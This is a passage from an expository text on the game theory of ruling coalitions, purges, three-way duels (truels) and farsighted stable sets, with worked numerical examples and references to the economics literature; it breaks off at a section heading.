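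People may also join the strongest contender when the outcome of a fight is uncertain. In the 2008 model, the stronger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn instead assume that attackers with power a defeat defenders with power d with probability aᵏ/(aᵏ + dᵏ). The larger k is, the more reliably the stronger side wins, and the 2008 model corresponds to a very large k. If k is above 1, the stronger of two survivors always attacks the weaker, but the weaker has some chance of winning. A weaker ally who expects this betrayal may therefore still join the strongest in the first attack.

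With k = 2, B would join C against A, the weakest ruler. B and C have a 90% chance of winning, and B then has a 39% chance of defeating C. This gives B about a 35% chance of ending up with everything, which is slightly better on average than a secure third of the income. Similarly, in Rome in 36 BC, Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three rulers. But Mark Antony, who was about as strong as Octavian, stood aside, and Octavian later defeated him too.

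With the same value of k but strengths of 10, 11 and 17, the two weaker rulers gain by uniting against the strongest. The weakest then has about a 27% chance of ending up with everything, compared with a 26% share if nobody attacks. He accepts because he is almost as strong as his partner and so has a fair chance in the second fight, when the two of them face each other.

Polborn and Polborn find that a higher k often doesn't restore the stability of the 2008 model, because they also allow one ruler to start a fight without anyone's consent. Suppose k = 8 and B attacks C. A would have preferred peace, but must now either help B or wait to fight the winner, who will probably be C. Helping gives A about a 9% chance of surviving as sole ruler, and waiting gives about 3%. So A helps, and B becomes sole ruler about 85% of the time. For k above 20, Polborn and Polborn find practically no stable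 group of three.

Their rulers care only about average income, and fighting destroys none of it. A ruler who feared death or a ruined country would be more reluctant to attack. Even so, the result shows that C's safety in the 2008 model depends on the assumption that A can prevent the fight by refusing. If B can start the fight alone, A's fear of B no longer protects C.

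## How the outcome shifts with numbers, power and the voting rule

Suppose fifteen generals of almost equal strength rule together by majority. In the 2008 model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, all fifteen can stay in office. If a sixteenth general of similar strength joins them, the others will remove whoever is strongest. If one of the fifteen dies instead, seven of the surviving fourteen will remove the other seven. Small changes in the number of rulers can therefore have very different effects, and so can changes in their strength or in the share of power a purge requires.

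### Why groups of 3, 7 and 15 last

We assume that the members' powers are so close that a larger group always outweighs a smaller one, and that one of any two groups of the same size is slightly stronger. We can then find the sizes that last by using the basic model's rule that a coalition breaks up if some smaller group inside it could remove the rest and then hold together.

As in the earlier examples, one person can rule alone, a pair breaks up, and a group of three lasts because nobody outweighs the other two. Groups of four, five and six break up because each contains three members who could remove the rest and would then be safe from one another. In a group of seven, three members are too weak to remove the other four. Four, five or six members could remove the rest, but they would then turn on one another, so all seven stay.

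The general proof is by induction. Suppose we have worked out every size up to k, and groups of k last.

- With k + 1 to 2k − 1 members, any k of them outnumber the rest. They can remove the others and hold together, so the larger group breaks up.
- With 2k members, the k strongest outweigh the k weakest, so this group breaks up too.
- With 2k + 1 members, any k of them face k + 1 opponents and lose. Groups of k + 1 to 2k could win but would not last. Nobody has a safe purge to propose, so all 2k + 1 stay.

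Each lasting size is therefore twice the previous one plus one: 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on. These are the numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1.

A group whose size is not a lasting one shrinks to the largest lasting size below it. In Riker's assembly of 101, majorities that looked only one step ahead shrank to one or two members. If the members have nearly equal power and anticipate all later purges, a single purge leaves 63. The lasting coalition with the least total power forms, so the 38 strongest members lose their seats. It is hard to believe that the strongest would be the ones purged, because the differences in strength may be too small for anyone to notice.

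The members also have to be closer to equal in power as the group grows. In a group of 2k + 1, the k strongest must have less power than the other k + 1 members combined. This is certain if the strongest member has less than (k + 1)/k times the power of the weakest. That limit is twice the weakest member's power in a group of three, but 8/7 of it, or about 14% more, in a group of fifteen.

### Committees with exactly equal votes

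If every member has exactly one vote, the lasting sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A pair is now safe, so any two members of a group of three can expel the third. A group of four is safe because two members have only half of the votes, and if three expelled the fourth, two of them would later expel the third. Groups of five, six and seven break up because four members can expel the rest. Eight is the next lasting size because four members again have only half of the votes.

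Egorov and Sonin use this case in a model of an oligarchy. One of N politicians will hold office, which brings material gains R and personal satisfaction worth B. If they draw lots among themselves, each can expect (R + B)/N. If one of them calls an open election, the candidates compete by promising voters a share of R, until the winner has promised all of it and keeps only B. None of the politicians wants an open election as long as (R + B)/N > B, which means R > (N − 1)B.

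Every oligarch would like the club to be smaller, but its members cannot always agree to shrink it. If R is ten times B, the condition allows up to ten members, but the largest club that can also resist expulsions has eight. If R falls to six times B, a club of eight no longer meets the condition, and its members have reason to compete for votes in public. Egorov and Sonin suggest that something like this happened in Mexico in the 1990s, when falling oil prices left the ruling party with less to protect.

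Egorov and Sonin published the survey containing this example in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2024. The March 2026 draft misprints the unstable sizes as 4, 5 and 6 instead of 5, 6 and 7, just after an explanation of why a club of four is stable.

Elsewhere, the survey defines a group of equals as stable only if it would survive almost any tiny change in its members' powers. By that definition, the stable sizes are again 1, 3, 7 and 15. Which sequence applies depends on whether members' powers can be exactly equal, as they can with votes but not with armies.

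Even on a committee, a small privilege can make a purge possible by breaking tied votes. Without a casting vote, all members of a committee of eight would be safe. Now suppose the chair has a casting vote, which we can represent by giving the chair slightly more than one unit of power. The chair and three colleagues can then expel the other four, and those who remain would hold together.

### A stricter voting rule can cost members their places

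Now suppose a purge needs more than a share α of the coalition's power, where α may be greater than one half. If groups of k nearly equal members last, they can break up a larger group of n when k is more than αn, or when n is less than k/α. If n is exactly k/α, the k strongest members still have slightly more than the required share. The next size to last is therefore the first whole number above k/α:

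next size = integer part of (last size ÷ α) + 1

For a two-thirds rule, the calculation is as follows.

| Last size | Last size ÷ 2/3 | Next size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 11 | 16.5 | 17 |

With exactly equal votes, the next size is instead k/α rounded up to a whole number, or k/α itself if that is already whole. Under a two-thirds rule, the sizes are then 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12.

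A stricter voting rule limits how much of the coalition a single purge can remove, but it doesn't make every group safer. Three rulers with nearly equal power are safe under majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. In the second case, the two strongest have just over two-thirds of the power, so they can remove the third, and they have no reason to hesitate because neither could then remove the other.

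If rulers A, B and C have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, raising the voting threshold makes some pairs safe from further purges before it makes them too weak to win.

| Threshold α | Who remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From 1/2 to 5/9 | A, B and C | No pair would hold together |
| From 5/9 to 4/7 | B and C | C can no longer remove B |
| From 4/7 to 7/12 | A and B | B can no longer remove A, and this pair has less total power |
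| From 7/12 to 5/8 | B and C | A and B are too weak to remove C |
| From 5/8 to 2/3 | A and C | C can no longer remove A, and this pair has less total power than B and C |
| From 2/3 to 3/4 | B and C | A and C are too weak to remove B |
| 3/4 or more | A, B and C | No pair is strong enough to purge anyone |

Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end. In the range from 4/7 to 7/12, for example, A and B together have 7 of the 12 units of power, enough to remove C. But B has only 4 of the pair's 7 units, too few to remove A afterwards. So the group shrinks from three to two even though purges have become harder.

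If a reformer raised the threshold from one half to two-thirds to protect the weakest ruler, A would therefore lose its place in government. A would be safe again only at three-quarters, where B and C together no longer have enough power for a purge. In general, everyone is safe once the weakest member has enough power to block a purge. At lower thresholds, making purges harder can help or hurt.

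### Unequal powers allow almost any size

The sequence 1, 3, 7, 15 depends on members having nearly equal power. The 2008 paper also shows that when powers are unequal, a lasting coalition under majority rule can have any number of members except two. Proposition 6, which concerns the strongest contender, gives a way to build such a coalition.

Any group that would break up can be made stable by adding a new strongest member who has slightly less power than the others combined, but more than the others would have without their weakest member. By Proposition 6, either everyone stays or the others remove the newcomer. The others won't remove the newcomer, because they would then break up themselves.

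For example, a fifth general with a power of 20, which is between the bounds of 19 and 22, can join the unstable group of generals with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The original four could defeat the newcomer together, but the general with 10 would lose office afterwards and therefore refuses to help, so all five stay. The same method works for any size from three upwards, because it only needs an unstable group with one fewer member, and a group is unstable whenever one member outweighs all the others combined.

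The model therefore predicts little from size alone. If we know only that a junta has five members, for example, we cannot tell whether it will last.

### One general's power, from very weak to dominant

To see how one member's power matters, suppose a general with power x rules by majority alongside generals with powers 3, 4 and 5. The chart shows his share of the income as x changes, with each block representing about 5%.

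| His power x | Who remains | His share | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0% | |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 3 and 4 | 18% | ████ |
| 2.5 | 2.5, 3 and 4 | 26% | █████ |
| 3.5 | 3, 3.5 and 4 | 33% | ███████ |
| 4.9 | 3, 4 and 4.9 | 41% | ████████ |
| 5.1 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0% | |
| 11.9 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0% | |
| 12.1 | 12.1 | 100% | ████████████████████ |

If his power is **below 1**, the generals with 3, 4 and 5 remove him and hold together. No pair lasts, so he would need two partners, and enough power to help the weaker one restrain the stronger. That takes more than 1 if his partners have 3 and 4 or 4 and 5, and more than 2 if they have 3 and 5.

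**When x is between 1 and 5**, he can form a lasting group with the generals who have 3 and 4. Its total power is 7 + x, which is more than half of the full 12 + x. It is also less than the total for any other group of three, including the 12 held by the generals with 3, 4 and 5. This group therefore forms, and the general with 5 loses office. His share of the group's power is x/(7 + x), which rises from 12.5% to almost 42% as x increases.

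**When his power is between 5 and 12**, the generals with power 3, 4 and 5 again form the lasting group with the least combined power. Their total of 12 is enough to remove him, so his share is zero.

**Above 12**, he outweighs all three combined and removes them. Any winning group must include him and so cannot stop him from taking over.

In effect, he and the general with 5 compete for one place beside the generals with 3 and 4. The weaker of the two gets it, if he is strong enough to help restrain the general with 4. If x is exactly 5, the two are tied and can join forces instead. They outweigh the others by 10 to 7, and each receives half. Neither can remove the other, but the partnership would end if one were even slightly stronger.

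Members of a coalition may act before one of them becomes dangerously powerful. Egorov and Sonin describe a ruling party with three factions, whose powers start at 3, 4 and 5. The first leader comes from the strongest faction, which gains one unit of power each period it holds the leadership. At 8, it would outweigh the other two combined, so they vote to replace the leader when his faction reaches 7. They choose the next leader from the weakest faction to delay the next replacement, because each replacement leaves every faction slightly worse off.

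### Small changes and missing members

Despite the jumps in the chart, almost every outcome stays the same after a small enough change in power, according to Proposition 1 of the 2008 paper. As long as there are no ties, the same people remain in the end if everyone's power shifts slightly, if the threshold moves slightly, or if people with very little power join at the start.

The predicted coalition depends on a limited number of comparisons of whether one group outweighs another. If none of these comparisons is a tie, a change smaller than every gap between the groups compared leaves the prediction the same.

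The powers of four members can also be treated as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. The points where two groups have equal power form a flat wall. Maclagan explains in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n* that such walls divide the space into regions, and that the order of all the groups stays the same within a region. Under majority rule, the model's outcome depends only on this order, so the same coalition survives everywhere in the region.

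Crossing a wall does not always change who remains. As the general's power rises from zero in the example above, it passes ten values at which one group ties with another, but only crossing those at 1, 5 and 12 changes the outcome.

Proposition 2 seems to contradict Proposition 1. It states that, under majority rule, adding or removing any single member breaks a self-enforcing coalition. The proof needs only one comparison, again assuming no ties:

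- **Adding a member.** Let X be a self-enforcing coalition and let i join it. If X outweighs i, the members of X can remove i and hold together as before. If i outweighs X, then i can remove them and rule alone. The enlarged group breaks up in both cases.
- **Removing a member.** Suppose i leaves X and the remaining group is self-enforcing. Then adding i back would break that group, as we have just seen. But adding i back gives X, which is self-enforcing. So the remaining group cannot be.

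The same reasoning shows that two separate self-enforcing coalitions can't merge, because the stronger one could remove the weaker.

The two propositions are compatible because Proposition 1 is about who is left at the end, while Proposition 2 is about whether the current group stays whole. Suppose someone with a power of 0.1 joins rulers A, B and C. The group of four does not last, as Proposition 2 requires. But A, B and C purge only the newcomer, so the final coalition is still A, B and C, as Proposition 1 requires.

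Removing an established member is a large change. If A's power falls gradually from 3, the coalition holds until that power drops below 1. C then outweighs A and B combined and can rule alone. A's death has the same result because it cuts A's power to zero. In every self-enforcing coalition with more than one member, each member has some minimum power below which the coalition breaks up.

When one of five generals with power 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 dies, the outcome depends on which one. If the strongest dies, the three weakest remove the general with 10. If any other general dies, the strongest outweighs the remaining three combined and takes everything. The weakest general, who receives only 3/42 of the income, is therefore as necessary to the group's survival as anyone else. The 2008 paper applies this reasoning to deaths in the Soviet Politburo.

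A group can still adapt in some ways under Proposition 2. If a successor immediately takes over a dead member's full power, the coalition is the same as before. A group could also grow safely by admitting several people at once. Three nearly equal rulers could admit four more and form a lasting group of seven, although each would then receive about a seventh of the income instead of a third. Under a stricter voting rule, even adding one person may be safe. With a two-thirds threshold, a ruler can take on an equal partner because neither can remove the other.

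### How errors in measuring power affect predictions

Proposition 1 establishes only that some small change is harmless, and the safe amount may be tiny. This makes the model harder to apply to a real government, because nobody knows exactly how much power a general or minister has.

Suppose each estimate may be wrong by up to a fraction e in either direction. If one group has an estimated power of P and its opponents have a smaller estimated power of Q, we can be sure that the first group is stronger only if

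e < (P − Q)/(P + Q)

Whether A, B and C stay together depends on how C's power of 5 compares with the combined 7 of A and B. The prediction that all three stay therefore holds if these figures are off by no more than about 17%.

The generals with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10 are much closer to a boundary, and errors of 5% are enough to reverse the prediction that they will remove the weakest. If the true powers are 2, 3.8, 6.65 and 10.5, the strongest general outweighs the middle two combined, so those two refuse to join the purge and all four stay in power.

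For a lasting group of n members with equal estimated power, the prediction is safe only if the error in each estimate is less than 1/n. That limit is about 33% for three members and 7% for fifteen. For sixty-three members it is about 1.6%, and estimates of political influence are unlikely to be anywhere near that precise. The sequence of stable sizes is therefore of little use for predicting what happens to large councils, unless power consists of countable votes. When members have equal votes, the sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8, and a small informal advantage for one member may upset it.

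Near a boundary, a small error in measuring power can lead to a large error in the prediction. An analyst who estimates the general's power at 4.9, with a possible error of 5%, cannot say whether the general will receive about 40% of the income or nothing. Reporting an average of 20% would be misleading, because neither outcome gives him that share. It would be better to report both outcomes and how likely each is.

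The rulers have to make these estimates too, and A and B may purge C if they are unsure which of the two is stronger. So even an analyst with perfect measurements could predict wrongly if the rulers are unsure.

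## Three-way duels and the survival of the weakest

In the 2008 model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the stronger side wins every fight, and nobody can start a fight without enough votes. A truel, or duel among three people, drops both assumptions. Each person shoots alone, may miss, and tries to survive the other two. Often the best shot is the most likely to die and the worst shot is the most likely to survive.

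### The rules of a truel

Each shooter has a fixed chance of killing the person they aim at, and all three know these chances. The outcome also depends on several other rules:

- The shooters may fire in a fixed order, in an order that chance decides shot by shot, or all at once.
- They may have unlimited bullets, or only enough for a known number of rounds.
- They may or may not have the option of missing on purpose by firing into the air.
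- Each may want to be the only survivor, or may simply want to stay alive.

Once one person is dead, the other two fight an ordinary duel. Suppose they take turns, and the person who fires first hits with chance x and the other with chance y. Let f be the first shooter's chance of winning. The first shooter wins at once with chance x, and if both miss, they are back where they started. So

f = x + (1 − x)(1 − y)f, which gives f = x/(x + y − xy)

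Firing first can make up for poor aim. Against an opponent who hits two times in three, a shooter who hits one time in three has a 3/7 chance of winning when firing first but only a 1/7 chance when firing second.

### One case in full

Suppose shooters A, B and C hit their targets with probabilities 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They take turns firing in that order until one is left, and they may miss on purpose. Each wants to be the only survivor. We can solve this three-way duel by backward induction.

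If all three are alive when C's turn comes, C shoots B. A then gets one shot at C and misses two times in three, so C has a 2/3 chance of winning. If C shot A instead, B would get the one shot at C, and C's chance would be only 1/3.

B therefore expects to die unless C dies first, and aims at C.

Now suppose A begins by missing on purpose. Two times in three, B kills C, and A then fires first in a duel with B, which A wins with chance 3/7. One time in three, B misses, C kills B, and A has a single shot at C. A's chance of surviving is

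2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%

B has to kill C and then beat A, and the probability of this is 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63. C has to survive one shot from each of the others, and the probability of this is 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63. The website Futility Closet (2010) gives the same odds in a version of the puzzle from David Silverman's book *Your Move* (1971).

Flitney and Abbott, in *Quantum two and three person duels*, also work out what would happen if A tried to hit someone.

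| A's first shot | A's chance if it hits | A's chance if it misses | A's chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | – | 25/63 | 75/189 (40%) |
| At C | 1/7 | 25/63 | 59/189 (31%) |
| At B | 0 | 25/63 | 50/189 (26%) |

Hitting either opponent leaves A worse off. If C dies, B fires first in the duel that follows, and if B dies, C kills A at once. A's best hope is to let the other two fight and then take the first shot at the survivor.

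### From a puzzle to a theory

The three-way duel problem began as a brain-teaser. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, traces it to a 1946 puzzle book by Kinnaird and a solution Larsen and Moser published in 1948. The economist Martin Shubik wrote about it in a 1954 essay, "Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?", and coined the word "truel" in the 1960s.

Shubik let chance pick the next shooter before every shot. This takes away A's reason to miss on purpose, because waiting no longer secures the first shot in the duel. All three now aim at their stronger opponent. A duel in random order also goes to each side in proportion to skill, so the odds are easy to find. Suppose the weakest, middle and strongest shooters have skills a, b and c. The strongest wins only by landing the first hit, which kills the middle shooter, and then beating the weakest:

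c/(a + b + c) × c/(a + c)

With skills of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, that comes to about 30%. The table compares it with two other sets of rules. Ferguson gives the figures for the fixed order, averaged over who starts. The last row follows from Amengual and Toral's result, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, that if the shooters picked targets at random, their chances would be proportional to their skills.

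| Rules | Weakest (0.4) | Middle (0.6) | Strongest (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, deliberate missing allowed | 48% | 19% | 33% |
| Random order, each aims at the stronger opponent | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Random order, random targets | 22% | 33% | 44% |

Under random order, then, the weakest shooter's advantage comes entirely from how the others choose their targets.

The mathematician D. Marc Kilgour developed much of the general theory. In *The simultaneous truel*, Kilgour (1971) studied truels in which everyone fires at once and found many cases in which the only equilibrium gives the poorest shot the best chance of survival. Flitney and Abbott based their calculation on his 1975 paper about truels in which players fire in a fixed order. In *Equilibrium points of Infinite Sequential Truels*, Kilgour (1977) allowed the odds in the final duels to be any numbers, instead of deriving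 them from the shooters' skills. Some of these truels have no equilibrium in which players respond only to who is alive and whose turn it is.

In 1997 Kilgour and the political scientist Steven Brams surveyed three-way duels for *Mathematics Magazine*. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) recounts their finding that small changes in the rules, such as the number of rounds, can completely change the best strategy. A few findings held up well across the versions they studied, including that the best shot is in a weak position and that pacts are fragile.

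People may choose to be poor shots if good aim is a handicap. Ferguson asked what would happen if three people chose their accuracy in turn before fighting under Shubik's rules. The first picks 0.5, the second picks 1, and the third picks slightly less than 0.5. Their chances of survival are 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12, so the worst shot does best. The strongest general who disarms to keep his place has a similar motive, though he wants to reassure his partners rather than get them to aim at someone else.

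### When the weakest does not do best

Being ignored early on does little for a shooter who is unlikely to win the final duel. If A hits one time in ten, B one time in two, and C every time, A should still miss on purpose, but then survives only 14% of the time, against 41% for B and 45% for C. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (Mastrakoulis and Kehagias, 2024) gives an example in which shooters may not miss on purpose and their hit probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The strongest shooter wins at least 62% of the time, whoever starts.

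The order of fire also matters. In the case with skills of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, C becomes the favourite instead of A if C fires before B. C kills B with its first shot and then survives A's shot with probability 2/3, which leaves A a 1/3 chance of winning.

Sometimes the weakest shooter, A, should help the middle one, B, by aiming at the best, C. If C never misses and B hits more than about 38% of the time, A should fire into the air, whatever A's own accuracy. Below that threshold, B may be too poor a shot to deal with C alone. With hit rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 1, A's chance of surviving is 28.5% from aiming at C and 27.6% from firing into the air, though C is the most likely survivor in both cases.

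The weakest shooter does best much less often if missing on purpose is against the rules. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (*Truels and strategies for survival*, 2019) simulated a million truels for each of many combinations of skills, with C always a perfect shot. Allowing A to fire into the air greatly enlarged the range of skills for which A was the most likely to survive.

Most of these results also assume Markov strategies, under which a missed shot doesn't affect what the others do next. Without this assumption, the two stronger shooters can sometimes force the weakest to fire. Suppose A, B and C have skills of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, B fires first, then C, then A, and nobody wins if all three pass in a row. In one equilibrium, B and C both pass, so A has to shoot at someone. A usually aims at B, because if the shot misses, B may respond by firing at C, which helps A. But if A kills B, C kills A.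 C wins about 75% of the time in this equilibrium, compared with 2% in the usual one, where B and C fire at each other.

### When nobody fires

If the shooters care only about their own survival, nobody has to fire. A killing gains them nothing, and it leaves one person who may shoot back. The computer scientist Donald Knuth made this argument in 1973, writing that someone who passes gives an opponent "no reason to shoot back" (quoted in *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel*, 2023). Knuth also argued that everyone should pass only when there are exactly three shooters. Chow (1996), in *Archive discussion*, reports that Knuth later agreed his 1973 paper was seriously flawed.

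Fear can also keep the peace among people who would each prefer to be the only one left. Suppose all three duelists are perfect shots and take turns, with no limit on the number of rounds. Whoever kills someone faces the remaining shooter, who fires next and never misses. Flitney and Abbott explain that nobody therefore wants to be the first to kill. If the rules forbid passing, the first shooter must kill one opponent and is then killed by the other, so he can choose which of them wins but cannot win himself.

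This peace requires good aim. Suppose three people of equal skill p will share a prize equally if nobody ever fires, so peace is worth 1/3 to each. Someone who kills a rival must then fire second in a duel with the survivor, and wins with chance (1 − p)/(2 − p). This chance is about 17% at p = 0.8, which is worse than peace, and 37.5% at p = 0.4, which is better. The two options are equally good at p = 1/2. In the case with skills of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, C would break the peace, because after killing B, C faces retaliation only from A and has a 2/3 chance of winning.

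Peace also requires that nobody knows when the last shot will come. In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) studied three-way duels with a fixed number of rounds. The players never miss, and they want first to survive and then to have as few surviving rivals as possible. In every version, at least one player shoots another in equilibrium. If there is one round and the players fire in a fixed order, the last can kill without fear of revenge. The second shooter usually prevents this by killing the last, while the first fires into the air and survives. With several rounds, exactly one player survives if they take turns, and nobody survives if they fire at the same time.

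An enforceable pact would help only in some of these truels. Bossert and colleagues show that if the shooters fire at once, no pair can be sure of gaining by breaking a peace pact, because their target can kill one of them in the same round. If they take turns, the first two can agree that one of them will kill the third before the third can fire.

### More than three shooters

With three shooters who must fire at someone, each should aim at the stronger opponent. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias extended the analysis to any number of shooters and found that each should aim at the opponent whose death would leave the shooter in the best position among the survivors. They proved that an equilibrium of this kind always exists. With four or more shooters, the best target is not always the strongest.

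In one example, four people have a 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 1 chance of hitting their target, and the person with 0.7 fires first. If he kills one of the perfect shots, he becomes the second-best of the remaining three, and the other perfect shot kills him. So he aims at the weakest person. If he succeeds, he becomes the weakest, and the two perfect shots turn on each other. This gives him a 66% chance of winning.

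Something like an alliance can also form without any agreement. In another example, four shooters have skills of 0.8, 0.4, 0.85 and 0.5, and each does best by firing at whoever is aiming at one particular other shooter. They act as two pairs whose members defend each other, although all four want to be the only survivor. With skills of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70, the three weakest all fire at the strongest, but he still wins between 49% and 67% of the time, depending on who shoots first.

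In larger groups, the best shot has more people to fear. Amengual and Toral simulated contests in which people with randomly chosen skill levels fired in random order, each aiming at their strongest opponent. With three shooters, perfect shots won most often, because many of their rivals were too weak to exploit their position. With four, the most successful skill level was about 0.45, and it fell toward zero as the number of shooters grew.

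### Truels and ruling coalitions

The three rulers with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 hold together because a purge needs the vote of someone who would be purged next. Three duelists who never miss hold their fire for a similar reason. Unlike the duelists, the rulers do not need unlimited rounds, because in the 2008 model a surviving pair can always vote again, so no purge is certain to be the last.

The comparison no longer holds when shooters can miss. Suppose the rulers' strengths are hit probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the rulers fire in that order until one is left.

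| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income in the coalition | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Chance of surviving the truel | 64% | 28% | 8% |

The coalition model predicts that all three members will stay in office, whereas two of the three shooters in the truel are certain to die. One reason for the difference is that shooter A, unlike ruler A, cannot stop B from attacking C.

Shooter A would not want to stop B anyway. Once C is gone, shooter A fires first in the duel with B and has a 65% chance of winning, whereas ruler A is certain to lose to B. Ruler A is safe because his vote is necessary, and shooter A is safe because the other two each have a more dangerous enemy.

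The other members of a ruling coalition can remove the strongest one only if their combined power exceeds his. In a truel, or three-way duel, power doesn't add up this way, because each shot hits or misses separately. The other two players aim at the best marksman even if he is only slightly better than they are.

Finally, the survivors gain nothing from a dead shooter's skill. Amengual and Toral also studied a version in which people try to convert one another to their opinion instead of killing, so the loser of each exchange joins the winner's side. With skills of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 and a random order, the weakest has a 36% chance of winning the ordinary truel and the strongest 29%. When losers change sides, the weakest opinion wins 23% of the time and the strongest 39%. The survival of the weakest is therefore a poor guide to struggles in which a fallen ruler's soldiers and officials join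 the victor.

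## Farsighted stable sets and games of plunder

In the 2008 model, a ruling coalition lasts if no smaller group inside it could purge the rest and then last itself. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already built a theory on this kind of reasoning in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their theory covers any contest in which groups can replace one outcome with another, including those where the losers stay and may fight again. Later economists have disagreed about how far ahead the people in such a contest should look.

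### The core and the stable set

One outcome defeats another if some group has the power to bring it about and every member of that group would gain. The core is the set of outcomes that nothing defeats. A stable set must meet two conditions:

- Internal stability: no outcome in the set defeats another outcome in the set.
- External stability: for every outcome outside the set, some outcome inside defeats it.

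Rulers A, B and C have strengths 3, 4 and 5, and an outcome is the group left in power. Every member of a winning subcoalition gains by purging the rest, so one coalition defeats another exactly when the first is a winning subcoalition of the second.

| Who rules | What defeats it | In the core? | In the stable set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| A and B | B alone | No | No |
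| A and C | C alone | No | No |
| B and C | C alone | No | No |
| A, B and C | Each of the three pairs | No | Yes |

The core contains only one-person rule. The stable set also contains the group of three, because the pairs that defeat it are all outside the set.

These four coalitions are also the self-enforcing ones, and the two sets coincide for any number of rulers. The set of self-enforcing coalitions is internally stable because none of them contains a smaller winning coalition that is also self-enforcing, and externally stable because every other coalition does contain one. Purges only shrink a coalition, so they can't cycle, and working up from the smallest coalitions therefore gives exactly one stable set.

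If losers can return, there may be no stable set. *The Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) discusses a standard example in which three people can form only pairs. A gets 3 with B and 2 with C, B gets 3 with C and 2 with A, and C gets 3 with A and 2 with B. Anyone left out gets nothing. If A and B are together, B leaves to join C. C then leaves B for A, and A leaves C for B, which restores the first pair. No set of pairs is stable, because a single pair fails to defeat one of the other two, and in any set of two or more, one pair defeats another. A permanent purge would break this cycle, because C could not join A once B and C had removed A.

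### Harsanyi's objection

In a stable set, an outcome can last even though another defeats it, as long as the replacement would not last. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1974 that this definition covers only one step. A group may not care that its first move leads to a temporary outcome, and may even make a move that hurts it at first in order to provoke the next one.

The problem appears in an example with two party leaders, Red and Blue, and a general. One of the leaders is in office and may hand power to the general. The general then runs a caretaker government until installing either leader for life. No other moves are possible.

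| Outcome | Red gets | Blue gets | The general gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red in office | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue in office | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Caretaker government | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red installed for life | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue installed for life | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Nobody gains immediately by handing over power, so the caretaker government is the only outcome that another outcome defeats. The core and the stable set both contain the other four. But if Red expects the general's support, handing over power will raise its payoff from 2 to 3.

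Harsanyi proposed a relation that later writers call indirect or farsighted dominance. One outcome indirectly dominates another if a chain of moves leads from the second to the first and everyone who moves prefers the final outcome to the one they move from. Payoffs along the way do not count. Here, "Red installed for life" indirectly dominates "Red in office", and "Blue installed for life" indirectly dominates "Blue in office".

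The objection doesn't affect the purge model. Dutta and Vohra (2017) point out in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability* that a second purge always removes somebody who took part in the first. That person would have refused to start the chain of purges, so the stable set stays the same when members look further ahead.

### Cautious and hopeful foresight

Harsanyi's relation does not specify what people should expect when a move could lead to several endings. In *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (1994), the game theorist Chwe assumed that they are cautious. His theory is meant for groups that act publicly, cannot make binding contracts and consider every later reaction.

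Chwe calls a set of outcomes consistent if every possible move away from one of them is deterred by some ending within the set that would leave at least one of the movers no better off than before. That ending can be the immediate result of the move or an outcome that indirectly dominates that result. The largest consistent set contains all the other consistent sets.

In the example, Red has a reason to stay in office because the general might install Blue, and Blue has a reason to stay because the general might install Red. The largest consistent set therefore contains everything except the caretaker government, like the classical stable set, although in the classical theory the two leaders never consider the general's choice.

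This approach usually gives an answer. Béal, Durieu and Solal (2007), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-games*, proved that the largest consistent set is never empty in games where a group can divide its gains among its members as it likes. But a remote danger can be enough to keep an outcome in the set, and Dutta and Vohra consider the approach better at identifying outcomes that cannot last than those that will.

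A farsighted stable set instead keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's two conditions but replaces "defeats" with "indirectly dominates". An outcome is excluded if just one promising chain leads from it to an outcome in the set. In the example, only the two lifetime appointments remain. Red and Blue each leave office hoping to be the one the general chooses.

Ray and Vohra (2015) also corrected a flaw in Harsanyi's own version, which let a group decide what people outside it would receive. To see why this matters, suppose A, B and C can produce 12 together, any pair can produce 6, and nobody can produce anything alone. A split of 4 each looks secure, because any pair already has 8 between them. But under Harsanyi's rules, C can upset it to reach a split of 3, 3 and 6:

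1. C takes nothing and assigns all 12 to A.
2. B, who now has nothing, assigns all 12 to C.
3. A and B, who now have nothing, settle for 3 each, and C receives 6.

Everyone who moves ends up with more than they had when they moved. But C produces nothing alone and cannot give A 12.

Ray and Vohra let a group choose payoffs only for its own members. The equal split is then a farsighted stable set by itself. If A, B and C have 3, 3 and 6, for example, A can leave. B and C can produce only 6, so at least one of them has less than 4 and leaves too. Everyone now has nothing and would gain from a split of 4 each.

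The same is true of any division that gives every smaller group strictly more than it could produce alone. These divisions seem the least likely to break down, yet Ray and Vohra show that Harsanyi's version excludes all of them. The correction makes no difference for Red, Blue and the general, because the rules of that example already limit what each person can do.

### Expectations that fit together

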